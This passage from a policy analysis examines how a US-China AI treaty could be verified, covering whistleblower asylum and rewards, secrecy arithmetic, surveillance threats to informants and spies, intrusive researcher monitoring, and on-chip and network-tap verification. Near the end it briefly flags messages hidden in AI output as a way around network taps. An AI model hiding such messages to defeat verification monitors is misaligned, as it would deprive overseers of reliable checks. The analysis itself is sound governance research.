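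Asylum for people with secret knowledge has precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The main international rules on refugees require a well-founded fear of persecution, and Scher and colleagues think states may need a further agreement to ensure that people who report AI violations qualify. Getting out of the country is the harder problem, because a government running a secret project can hold its engineers' passports, and its border guards are unlikely to honor a travel document from the organization investigating it.

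Article X could also put informants' lives at risk. It requires the technical body to protect informants' identities, but makes no exception for their reports when the body shares its information with the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese violation, the Chinese government would receive the report. Even with the name removed, the report would contain facts that only a few people knew, which could identify the engineer. A workable version would need to exempt informants' reports from sharing, and both governments would have to accept that the secretariat was withholding these reports from them.

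Baker and colleagues focus on how an informant could reach the verifier. A secure internet connection doesn't help someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk is under a camera, so Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a nearby building that the verifier controls. The host would have to send all the relevant staff so that a visit would not reveal who had something to report.

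During the visit, employees could check what their employer had declared. In one arrangement, the employer loads its declarations onto a computer, and an employee reads the parts about their own work. A representative of each side sits in the room, but neither can see the screen. The employee can then tell the verifier whether those parts are true without showing anyone the code. This arrangement would also solve the electrician's problem.

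The two sides would agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask and what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a violation and say where to look for proof, but not hand over models, data or code. The host could learn from its employees whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets. That is a reasonable safeguard against spying, but it also gives the host an excuse to question every employee about the visit. An agreement should probably let employees complain about improper questions without requiring them to describe the whole conversation.

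### Paying people to betray their country

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects because of their information. According to Scher, it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

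A treaty organization could not copy this exactly, because it has no obvious way to collect a fine from China or the United States. Its members would have to pay into a reward fund in advance, and they might also object to paying informants. Scher and colleagues leave cash rewards out of their draft and acknowledge that some would see such rewards as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries."

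The usual reply is that the country has consented to such reports. Baker and colleagues expect governments to regard a formal whistleblower program as legitimate, unlike espionage. A state that signs the treaty has told its citizens they may report violations, so an engineer who reports one is using a procedure the government approved. The same rules apply to the other side's engineers.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash movement. To protect a world without nuclear weapons, he wanted every country to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. This duty would make reporting an act of loyalty and extend it beyond insiders to anyone who noticed something odd. For AI, a report might come from a neighbor who hears chillers running all night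 at a factory that looks empty.

The government's consent answers the moral objection well, at least while the government means to keep its promise. It helps the informant much less, because there is nothing to report until some part of that government has decided to cheat. Police states have also used a duty to inform against their own citizens. A narrow right to report specified violations, with rewards paid from a joint fund only after independent confirmation, would be easier to defend than a general duty.

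Offering insiders money and asylum affects how long a secret lasts. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible," which describes a conspiracy whose members have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it. A treaty's protections are meant to make secret AI projects defectible, while a state that runs such a project will try to give insiders more to lose by talking.

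### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose *N* people know about a violation and each has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 500 insiders know about a violation and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. If fear of identification cuts each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the overall chance falls to about 22 percent. It falls to the same level if only 50 people know and each still has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting.

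| People who know | Yearly chance that each reports | Chance of a report within a year | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 92% | 47% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 22% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The last column matters because a large hidden project could finish its training run in about three months, and a report that arrives afterward cannot prevent the violation.

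Nobody knows the value of *p*. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates it from three American secrets that insiders exposed. The highest estimate, about 0.025 percent a year, comes from the exposure of flawed forensic work at the FBI, which Grimes assumes 500 people knew about for six years. At that rate, a project with 500 insiders would have a 12 percent chance of exposure each year. The estimates from the National Security Agency's internet surveillance and the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors withheld treatment from Black men, are both about 0.0004 percent, which would give the same project a 0.2 percent chance each year.

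Grimes presents these rates as lower bounds. For the surveillance program, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000, although far fewer people probably knew. But his sample contains only secrets that came out, which biases the estimates upward. All three secrets also came from a country with a free press. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program from the early 1970s in violation of the treaty it had just signed, and no senior scientist described it to the West until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. If 30,000 people worked on it for 16 years, that is one such report in 480,000 person-years. Many of them may not have known what the work was for, and keeping workers uninformed is one way a state keeps a secret.

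The 0.5 percent in the example is about 20 times Grimes's highest estimate, so it is optimistic. Rewards and asylum might raise the rate that far, but there is no evidence yet that they would in a hostile state.

Insiders' decisions are also linked, although the formula treats them as independent. Insiders hear the same speeches about national survival, work for the same managers and go through the same loyalty checks. If the police arrest one of them, the others become more afraid. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the whole staff is loyal or frightened, and each person has a 0.05 percent chance of reporting, and a 20 percent chance that the staff is disillusioned, and each person has a 2.3 percent chance. The average chance per person is still 0.5 percent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 92 percent to 38 percent, because a disillusioned staff would produce about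 a dozen reports and a loyal or frightened one usually none.

A state can also reduce the number of people who know. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organization as the obvious ways to defeat a whistleblower program. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb. AI may make it easier to keep the group small by replacing engineers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues think a project would still need some people, for instance to lead it and maintain the buildings. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state would need someone to remove that behavior before it cheated, and that person could also report the state.

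### From discovery to publication

An insider can give themselves away at any point between finding the evidence and seeing it published. In May 2017 Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, printed a classified National Security Agency report on Russian hacking of election systems and mailed it to *The Intercept*, a news website. A reporter sent a copy to the government to check that it was real. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it. Only Winner had emailed *The Intercept* from a work computer, and those emails were about a podcast. The FBI arrested her two days before the story appeared, and a court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

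The access records reduced the suspects to six, and an innocent email identified one of them. An AI laboratory keeps similar records of who opens a file or enters a server room. If an insider looks for proof of a violation in files outside their job, the search may stand out, so the safest evidence is what the insider sees during ordinary work.

Contacting an inspector is dangerous for an insider because phone records can link the two. Sending the evidence creates another record, whether it travels through a network or across a border. Once the text is published, the host can look for clues to the author in its style and facts.

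Checking an informant's evidence can be as risky as publishing it. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant near Dimona, took about 60 photographs there and brought them to the *Sunday Times* in London in 1986. The newspaper had published forged diaries of Adolf Hitler three years earlier, so it spent weeks questioning Vanunu and consulting nuclear experts. It also asked the Israeli embassy for comment, and a rival paper printed Vanunu's photograph before the checks were finished. On September 30 an Israeli agent who had befriended him in London persuaded him to fly to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. The *Sunday Times* published the story five days later. Vanunu spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

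Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu was not reporting a breach of it, and a clause like Article X would not have covered him. But an informant under an AI treaty would face the same delay while the secretariat checked the claim, and would need to be somewhere safe before the accused government heard about it.

### How well the protections work

A treaty secretariat could routinely rewrite every report in neutral language, making it harder to identify the insider by comparing writing styles. This would not have helped Winner, who was not identified by her writing.

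Leaving out details protects the informant more effectively, though it makes the report less useful. An address is often the best compromise. Builders, drivers and neighbors may all know where a site is, whereas only a few engineers know how many chips it contains. The address may also be all the verifier needs. If satellite and electricity data have already flagged 32 suspicious buildings, a tip with the right city could narrow the list to two or three. The verifier could then request an inspection based on the satellite images, without mentioning the tip.

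Interviewing all staff hides which employee reported a violation. Baker and colleagues add that all interviews should be the same length, because a longer one could identify the informant. The timing of an inspection could also reveal who the informant is. If 500 employees each have one interview a year, about ten are interviewed in any week, and a surprise inspection a few days later would make the host suspect those ten. Monthly ten-minute interviews would avoid this problem and take about 83 hours a month, which would fit in one interview room. This would be impractical at the chipmaker TSMC or Amazon's cloud division, which each have around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to interview only the most relevant staff there.

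The host also decides whom to send, so it could leave out the people who know the most or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, and testing whether people have the knowledge their jobs require. These checks are one of the better uses of pervasive identification for a verifier, but they work only at declared organizations, because the staff of a secret military laboratory will never appear on the list. A former colleague of theirs might be on it, however, and could tell the verifier that several coworkers had left without saying where they were going.

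Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. A neutral building protects the conversation from hidden microphones, and a neutral country also gives the employee a chance to stay abroad. To prevent that, the inspected country may keep the employee's family behind or send an official along. Neutral locations therefore protect people least when the inspected country is breaking the treaty. Routine interviews can still be useful, because if the country suddenly stops sending people, that warns the other side.

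### False reports and forged evidence

Rewards and asylum also give people a reason to lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States repeated the claim when it argued for war in 2003, and the engineer later admitted making it up. A government could also send false reports to waste a rival's inspection quota or to discredit the reporting channel before a real informant used it.

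How much a report should worry a government depends on how often false reports arrive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has a secret project with 500 insiders. The table shows how that estimate should change after a year with at least one convincing report and after a year with none. It assumes that false reports are equally likely whether or not the project exists.

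| Yearly chance that each insider reports | Report arrives, 20% yearly chance of a false one | Report arrives, 2% yearly chance of a false one | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 71% | 0.4% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 38% | 4% |

Good screening of reports makes a very large difference, and so does the safety of informants, even if nobody ever reports anything. A year without reports cuts the estimated probability of a violation from 5 percent to less than half a percent if insiders feel fairly safe, but barely changes it if they are afraid. A government that keeps its promises therefore benefits from protecting informants on its own territory, because their silence is then evidence that it is complying.

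Forged documents used to contain mistakes that an outsider could find. In March 2003 the IAEA showed that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes, partly because one carried the signature of a minister who had left office years before. A forger can now use a language model to check such details before sending a letter, and can use AI to produce photographs of server halls that do not exist. A government can also dismiss a real photograph of a violation as an AI fake.

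The best way to test a report is to check it against evidence that the informant could not have invented. If an informant sends a picture of a hidden data center, the verifier can check whether the building at the given address has chillers on its roof, which a forger could not put there. The verifier can also compare chip serial numbers with a registry, and a delivery date with satellite images from that week. Secretariats should treat documents as leads for this kind of check and never as proof by themselves. Anonymous reports need checking most, because the verifier can't ask the sender what they saw or how they know. Baker and colleagues would likewise pay rewards only for independently confirmed claims.

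### Whistleblower law in the United States, Europe and China

American law on AI whistleblowers is a patchwork. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch mainly object that most laws protect private-sector workers only when they report something illegal, whereas many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

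California's SB 53 protects warnings about AI safety only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with protection for contractors as well. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A separate bill, which Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced in October in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*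 (2026), would protect people who expose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. This protection has applied since August 2, 2026. Workers need reasonable grounds for believing what they report, and they can go to the authorities without telling their employer first. But neither law would cover a secret state project, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

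China has no comparable law for AI workers. Its cybersecurity law lets anyone report dangerous conduct, and its rules on generative AI let users complain about services that break them, but these reports go to Chinese agencies. Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization is a crime that can lead to life imprisonment, and the government pays rewards to citizens who report suspected spies. A colleague could therefore be rewarded for reporting an engineer who contacted a treaty secretariat.

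Domestic laws generally protect insiders who report to particular recipients. In the United States, these are usually regulators, the police, members of Congress or the worker's own superiors. The federal law on trade secrets, for example, protects someone who confidentially reports a suspected crime to an American official or a lawyer, but does not mention foreign organizations. Telling a joint US-Chinese secretariat about a classified project could be a crime under the Espionage Act, even if the project violated the treaty.

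In 1929 a magazine edited by Carl von Ossietzky revealed that Germany was secretly building up an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. A German court convicted Ossietzky of betraying military secrets in 1931. German case law at the time protected secrets even when they concerned illegal activity, and a citizen who wanted the law enforced had to go to German authorities, not a foreign government. Ossietzky received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while in Nazi custody. In 1992 Germany's highest criminal court refused to reopen the case after his daughter tried to have the conviction overturned.

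The parties to an AI treaty could change this by naming the secretariat as a lawful recipient in their own secrecy and whistleblower laws. The EU offers a small precedent, because a worker in France or Poland can report a company directly to the European Commission, which their own government does not control. The United States and China would have to grant the same right for classified projects, which is a lot to ask of either. Even then, a government that had decided to cheat would control the courts that applied the law. Asylum is the only one of these protections that another country can provide without that government's help, and it is only available to people who have already left.

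## Intelligence officers, informants and counter-surveillance

Some people who know about a secret AI project would never contact a treaty secretariat, but they might talk to a foreign intelligence officer or mention the project on a phone that a foreign agency has tapped. This kind of covert monitoring is the last of the six layers Baker and colleagues describe. Scher expects intelligence gathering and whistleblowing to be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects.

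Intelligence officers recruit people with access to secrets and keep in contact with them, often in person. Signals intelligence agencies intercept calls and messages. In cyber operations, government hackers break into computers and copy what they find. Agencies can also trace payments, and Scher suggests looking for ones that point to rented AI chips or newly hired researchers.

Covert monitoring and inspection can work together. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant near Qom, which their intelligence agencies had been watching. IAEA inspectors visited it the next month. Scher expects a small AI project to be harder to find, because a few chips may be its only notable physical trace.

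An inspector works with the host's consent and under the treaty's protection. A spy breaks the host's laws, even when looking for violations of a treaty the host has signed. The host can only expel a spy posing as a diplomat, but it can imprison one posing as a businessperson. The spy's source is usually a citizen of the host country and has no protection. International law doesn't settle whether spying in peacetime is itself unlawful. No general treaty prohibits it, lawyers disagree about whether it violates the host's sovereignty, and nearly every government spies on others while punishing those who spy on it.

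Inspectors' findings are also easier to use as evidence. A government can present an inspection report to a treaty council, but publishing a spy's report may reveal who the spy is. If the government withholds the report, other governments have to take its word. They have had good reason to doubt such claims since the 2003 Iraq war, which the United States and Britain justified with intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong.

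### What the FBI's auditors found

The best public evidence on how surveillance endangers this work is an audit by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) examines how well the FBI protects its staff, sources and operations from ubiquitous technical surveillance. The public version, from June 2025, has long passages blacked out. The FBI sorts the surveillance data into five kinds, and the last column below gives illustrative examples of how each could expose a source.

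| Kind of data | What it includes | How it could expose a source |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and physical | Camera footage, people watching | A camera records the source and an officer entering the same café |
| Electronic signals | Mobile phones and other devices | Their two phones are often in the same place |
| Financial | Transactions linked to an account holder | Both pay by card in the same small town |
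| Travel | Hotels, flights, border crossings | Their foreign trips keep coinciding |
| Online | Advertising data, social media | An app records the source's visit to an embassy |

Some officials at the FBI and the CIA called the threat "existential" to the way they work. The auditors attribute the threat to commercially available technology that now lets less sophisticated countries and criminal groups exploit such data. They cite a 2015 finding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that four card transactions were enough to identify 90 percent of cardholders in supposedly anonymous records.

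The audit's most serious example comes from the investigation of the Mexican drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. In 2018 someone connected to his cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out some who might interest the cartel, including an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain a record of calls and the phone's location. According to the FBI, the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The FBI agent on the case said the cartel used this information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

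The hacker started with a known person at the embassy door and used the phone and cameras to trace that person's contacts, which avoided having to search a city of millions for informants. A host government could start with a treaty inspector or a diplomat in the same way, with the added advantage of owning the cameras.

In another case, the head of an organized crime family suspected an employee of informing and searched the employee's call logs for numbers connected to law enforcement. The auditors redacted what happened next.

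The FBI was slow to respond, and in December 2022 the auditors warned its director that the response was "disjointed and inconsistent". The bureau then classed the threat as a top-level risk and formed a team of about 30 people from across its divisions to list the weaknesses. When the auditors asked for the team's analysis, they received a single page of generalities. The counterintelligence division had already completed a much more detailed study of how surveillance could compromise a typical case, but had shared it so narrowly that the office running the new team did not know about it until the auditors asked.

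The auditors recommended that the FBI include every known weakness in its plan, finish a strategy that gives named officials the authority to carry it out, settle who is in charge when an incident occurs, and expand advanced training. The FBI neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations but promised corrective action. It later matched each weakness in the detailed study to a planned measure or declared it an acceptable risk. All employees now take a 45-minute course every two years. The advanced courses are optional and have few places, and the Justice Department refused two requests for money to expand them.

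The audit is strong evidence that the FBI was badly organized, but weaker evidence about the size of the threat. Its examples come from the FBI itself, and the public version doesn't include the number of sources the bureau has lost. Officials who want more staff and money also have a reason to call a threat existential.

In September 2026 the inspector general published a follow-up audit of the rest of the Justice Department. According to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Warns About Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2026), an article on a small commentary site, the department had no common definition of the threat and no office responsible for coordinating a response. Of the 16 components and units the auditors interviewed outside the FBI, only one, at the Drug Enforcement Administration, had written its own definition. The department listed 46 training courses that might be relevant, but none dealt specifically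 with the threat.

This matters for a treaty as well as for spying. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a Chinese engineer could report to an American agency that had never trained its staff to protect such an informant.

### What has happened to false identities

Intelligence officers abroad have traditionally relied on cover, meaning a false job and sometimes a false name. *Hard target espionage in the information era* (Cunliffe, 2021) examines how well cover still works in Russia and China. Border scanners link a traveler's fingerprints, irises and face to the name in the passport, so the same person can't easily return under another name. A US intelligence officer quoted by Cunliffe described this as "one and done." Russia adopted a rule in 2014 requiring visa applicants to give biometric data, and in 2017 China began a program to fingerprint all foreign visitors. Neither country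 normally takes fingerprints for diplomatic visas, though border officers may fingerprint a diplomat they pull aside.

The danger depends on what a government uses its scanners for. In leaked documents from about 2012, the CIA judged that European border systems posed only a "minimal identity threat" to its officers, because European countries used them for immigration and law enforcement rather than to catch spies. Russia and China give counterintelligence a much higher priority.

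Border officers can also look a traveler up online. They expect a business consultant to have old colleagues, photographs and a professional profile, and a profile only six months old looks fake. Real photographs can be as dangerous as missing ones, since a forgotten graduation picture on a classmate's blog may link a false name to a real one. Cunliffe mentions a Russian search tool that matched social media photographs with about 70 percent reliability, which is poor by current standards.

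But a thin online history is weak evidence by itself. Spies are so rare that even if only 5 percent of ordinary visitors have a thin history, those visitors will far outnumber the spies. So Cunliffe expects border officers to let a doubtful traveler in and mark them for surveillance.

Missing data can reveal much more in a small group. About a decade ago, hackers whom US officials linked to China stole the US government's personnel files. The CIA kept its own records, so the stolen files did not include its officers. Cunliffe quotes the journalist Gordon Corera, who observed that an intelligence service could compare the files with an embassy's staff and suspect anyone who was absent. If 20 of 200 employees were intelligence officers, and the files also lacked 5 percent of the other 180, 29 people would be missing, and 20 of them would be intelligence officers.

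People who avoid devices can attract attention for the same reason. Fraser Sampson, formerly Britain's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, argues that "there's nothing so high profile as a low profile." In *Exposed*, he also argues that governments will find it much harder to give informants and witnesses new identities, because banks and other services increasingly use biometrics to detect impersonators. He offers examples rather than measurements, and is now a director of Facewatch, a face recognition company.

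Better evidence shows that separate phones can give people away. In 2011 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, caught CIA informants in Beirut. Landau (2025) explains in *The FBI’s Dangerous Failure to Adapt to the Digital Age* that Hezbollah obtained phone companies' records and looked for small groups of people who communicated only with each other. Ordinary people also call relatives, shops and doctors, so a phone used for one secret purpose stood out. The United States had been using similar methods in Iraq and Afghanistan for years.

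Former officers have suggested using one false name per country or none at all, but Cunliffe finds problems with both. Because countries share biometric data, an officer may have to use the same false name across a whole group of countries. An officer who works under their real name can't work undercover again after being exposed once. Cunliffe concludes that officers should assume the other side knows who they are. They may still be able to collect information, but they put anyone they meet at risk.

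### How spies adapt

Human spying has always been difficult in closed countries. According to Cunliffe, the CIA is known to have recruited and run only one noteworthy agent entirely inside Moscow during the Cold War, the engineer Adolf Tolkachev. Most of its other Soviet sources had traveled abroad or volunteered. Cameras and scanners may therefore be returning Moscow and Beijing to Cold War conditions after a few easier decades, rather than ending human spying as some predict. In that case, intelligence agencies would still get a few well-placed sources.

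A foreign government seems to have had a source at the top of China's nuclear industry, which any nuclear treaty with China would have to monitor. In 2011 a Chinese general, Jin Yinan, told what he thought was a private audience that Kang Rixin, the head of China's national nuclear corporation, had spied for a foreign country. The public charge against Kang was bribery.

Techdirt's *There Is No 'Going Dark'* cites anonymous sources who describe spies adapting to surveillance by meeting their contacts in countries with fewer cameras and scanners. But Cunliffe reports that Russia restricts foreign travel by more than four million people in government, the armed forces and the security services, and that China's senior leaders need permission to leave the country. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were also telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to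 avoid visiting the United States.

Officers can also communicate with their sources online and meet them less often. Alex Younger, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called cyberspace a "golden opportunity" in 2018. But news reports that year blamed a flawed CIA communication system for the arrest and execution of many agents in China and Iran. Iranian investigators had apparently found parts of the system with Google searches. Cunliffe cites a former case officer, David Gioe, who thinks that video calls build less trust than meetings in person, and trust matters a great deal to someone risking execution.

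Intelligence agencies can do without some human sources. Landau describes how the US National Security Agency feared in the late 1990s that encryption would leave it "deaf", so it turned to breaking into computer networks, with great success.

Government surveillance data are an attractive target for such break-ins. In the Salt Typhoon operation, discovered in 2024, Chinese hackers broke into American telecommunications companies and reached databases of US government requests for communications data. Landau concludes that Beijing could use them to learn which of its spies the United States had discovered. Iranian hackers also used Israeli home security cameras to aim missiles more accurately.

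A state's own surveillance could expose its hidden AI project. Its cameras and phone networks record the project's engineers on their way to work along with everyone else, so a foreign agency that copied those records could search them for the pattern of a secret workplace. The state could delete the engineers from its databases, but the gaps might then identify them, as gaps might have done at an American embassy. Collecting less data near the site would be safer, but few security services would accept that easily.

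### Closed and open states

Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, called the intelligence contest in Moscow "an asymmetric fight." China and Russia can follow foreign diplomats with large security services, search phones at the border and require internet companies to store data where the government can access it. American agencies also use cameras, fingerprints and visa applicants' social media accounts, but courts, journalists and Congress limit what they can do. Without using spies, Chinese intelligence can learn a great deal about American AI companies from permits, job advertisements, court cases and newspapers.

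American companies also collect and sell enormous amounts of personal data. In *Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance Demands Broader Data Protections*, Sherman (2025) argues that stronger privacy law would help protect national security staff. Since April 2025, a US rule has restricted sales of large sets of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries, but it can't recover data that China has already bought or stolen.

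Differences in openness affect how much inspection each side needs. Suppose both governments want a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation. Covert and public sources alone would give China a 45 percent chance of detecting an American violation, but would give the United States only a 20 percent chance of detecting a Chinese one. If inspections work independently of these sources, the chance *x* that inspections alone must provide satisfies

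1 − (1 − covert chance)(1 − *x*) = 0.6.

| | Chance from covert and public sources | Chance needed from inspections |
|---|---|---|
| China watching the United States | 45% | 27% |
| United States watching China | 20% | 50% |
| United States, if surveillance defeats most of its spies | 5% | 58% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the two governments could disagree about inspections even if both were honest. The United States would ask for nearly twice as much as China needed, and China would see the difference as a demand to give up secrets for nothing. In the last row, the United States loses three-quarters of what it could learn on its own and needs only slightly better inspections to compensate. Surveillance would harm Washington much more if its sources inside China were good to begin with.

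The imbalance is smaller than a comparison of street cameras suggests. The United States has excellent satellites and signals intelligence, and many allies that share information with it. China might reasonably think it is the more exposed of the two. Openness also makes American promises easier to believe, because the United States would have to hide a secret project from American reporters as well as Chinese spies.

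### Monitoring the researchers

Some verification proposals would have governments watch AI researchers much as security services watch suspected spies. In June 2026 Scher estimated that the people capable of advancing the most powerful AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. Under Scher's draft catalog of measures, companies with high-risk staff might have to:

- install monitoring software on work devices, with international inspectors overseeing it
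- keep researchers in secure rooms without personal phones
- submit research plans and results for review before work starts or results appear
- have several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way

Researchers might also face lie detector tests and searches of their homes or computers, possibly with approval from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. In sting operations, undercover officers would offer researchers work on a secret project to see who agreed. Scher lists these measures without endorsing all of them, and warns that governments could misuse them for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research.

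Such monitoring could affect many innocent people, as research on lie detectors illustrates. Scher cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, which considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence justified. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, while a more lenient one would fail about 40 innocent people but miss eight spies. Scher proposes using even unreliable results as a reason to investigate further, but investigating 1,600 innocent people would damage people's careers.

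Reviewing research before publication would also raise constitutional problems in the United States, where a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Investigators might also choose suspects by ethnicity. The Justice Department prosecuted a number of scientists of Chinese descent under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, and several of the cases collapsed. A US–China treaty that required investigators to look for researchers with suspicious foreign contacts could easily lead to similar prosecutions.

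China has fewer legal obstacles to monitoring its researchers, which also makes abuse more likely. The treaty would give security services an internationally approved reason to watch scientists, and they could use the same software to find anyone who contacted the secretariat. Sting operations would also discourage informants, since an engineer approached by a genuine foreign verifier might suspect a trap. A treaty should avoid any measure that would scare off whistleblowers, because they are among the best ways to find a covert project.

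Scher suggests a less intrusive method for declared companies, in which AI software would check their code for banned research and report only what is relevant to compliance. Monitoring AI systems that do research also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Neither method would find a secret project, and both depend on software that the company can't fool.

### What a treaty could say about spying

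A treaty can require a host government to leave inspectors' families and devices alone, because both sides know who the inspectors are. It can't protect covert monitors in the same way, because the host can't promise not to follow people it hasn't identified and is unlikely to promise to ignore any it does identify.

Treaties from SALT I to New START protect satellites and other remote sensors, but extending that protection to human sources would be difficult. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it firmly opposed the abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. Beijing would probably reject an AI treaty that expressly permitted spying, and Congress would also dislike it.

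Governments could instead leave spying itself unaddressed and agree on how to treat the spies they catch. Cunliffe describes an old unwritten rule that Russian security officers mostly reserved violence for foreign officers who provoked them. It had broken down by 2016, when a Russian guard injured a CIA officer outside the US embassy in Moscow so badly that the officer had to leave the country for treatment. The parties to an AI treaty could put a modest version of the rule in writing, agreeing to notify the embassy promptly and to expel captured officers instead of harming them. This would not protect local sources, since no government would agree to spare its own citizens who spy.

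Cyber operations need stricter limits. A hacker who can enter an AI company's network to check a training run may also be able to steal the finished model or sabotage the run, and the company can't tell which the hacker intends. The parties could at least agree not to hack the chip registry, the secretariat's computers or the monitoring equipment, because both would rely on these to verify compliance.

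The treaty would also have to settle whether a government may use what its spies discover. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, a request for an inspection must rest on data from the treaty's sensors or on technical information that a state has lawfully gathered itself. That wording would exclude tips from human sources, which would be a serious loss in an AI treaty because such tips may be the only way to learn about a small site. A better rule would let each government choose sites for its annual quota of inspections without explaining why, and would base any finding of a violation only on what the inspectors see there. A government could then act on a spy's report without revealing it, but would waste one of its inspections if the spy was wrong.

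## Monitoring that reveals less to the monitor

Devices such as power meters could take over some of the work that puts inspectors, informants and spies at risk of being followed or arrested by a host government. But a device that can check whether a training run is legal has to operate close to a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and it runs around the clock.

The three technical designs that Baker and colleagues describe would work only at declared sites.

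| Design | What it records | Who analyzes the record | What leaves the site | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Software, models and jobs on the chip | A computer the verifier trusts | Signed statements | Both governments have to trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or out of the building | A secure cluster that both sides guard | Digital fingerprints, then a verdict | Messages hidden in AI output, and other routes out |
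| Power sensors and rerunning | Electric current, plus the operator's record of its work | The verifier's software and a secure cluster | Current readings or alarms, then a verdict | No test on a large cluster or against a determined state |

### Security features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have features that a treaty could use. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software has an approved digital signature. Confidential computing encrypts the data a chip is working on and produces a signed statement of which software and model the chip has loaded. Under a treaty, approved software could log every job. The log would stay on site, and a trusted computer would report only whether the jobs matched the operator's declaration.

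Companies sell confidential computing to cloud customers who don't want the cloud provider to read their data. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists the technology's weaknesses. Users have to trust the chip's designer and its handling of the encryption keys, protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited, and current versions are usually impractical for the largest models.

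A treaty makes these weaknesses worse because the suspect is now a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in its own laboratories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the gap between commercial security and what a treaty would need "substantial" but narrowing. China and the United States would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a state opponent. Flaws in the silicon also cannot be patched after the chip leaves the factory.

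On-chip features would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they are the hardest design for two rivals to trust. Many older chips would also need replacing.

### Network taps

In Baker and colleagues' version, devices copy the data that chips exchange during a job, and a secure computer checks whether the data fit the declared work. These devices could work with existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chips.

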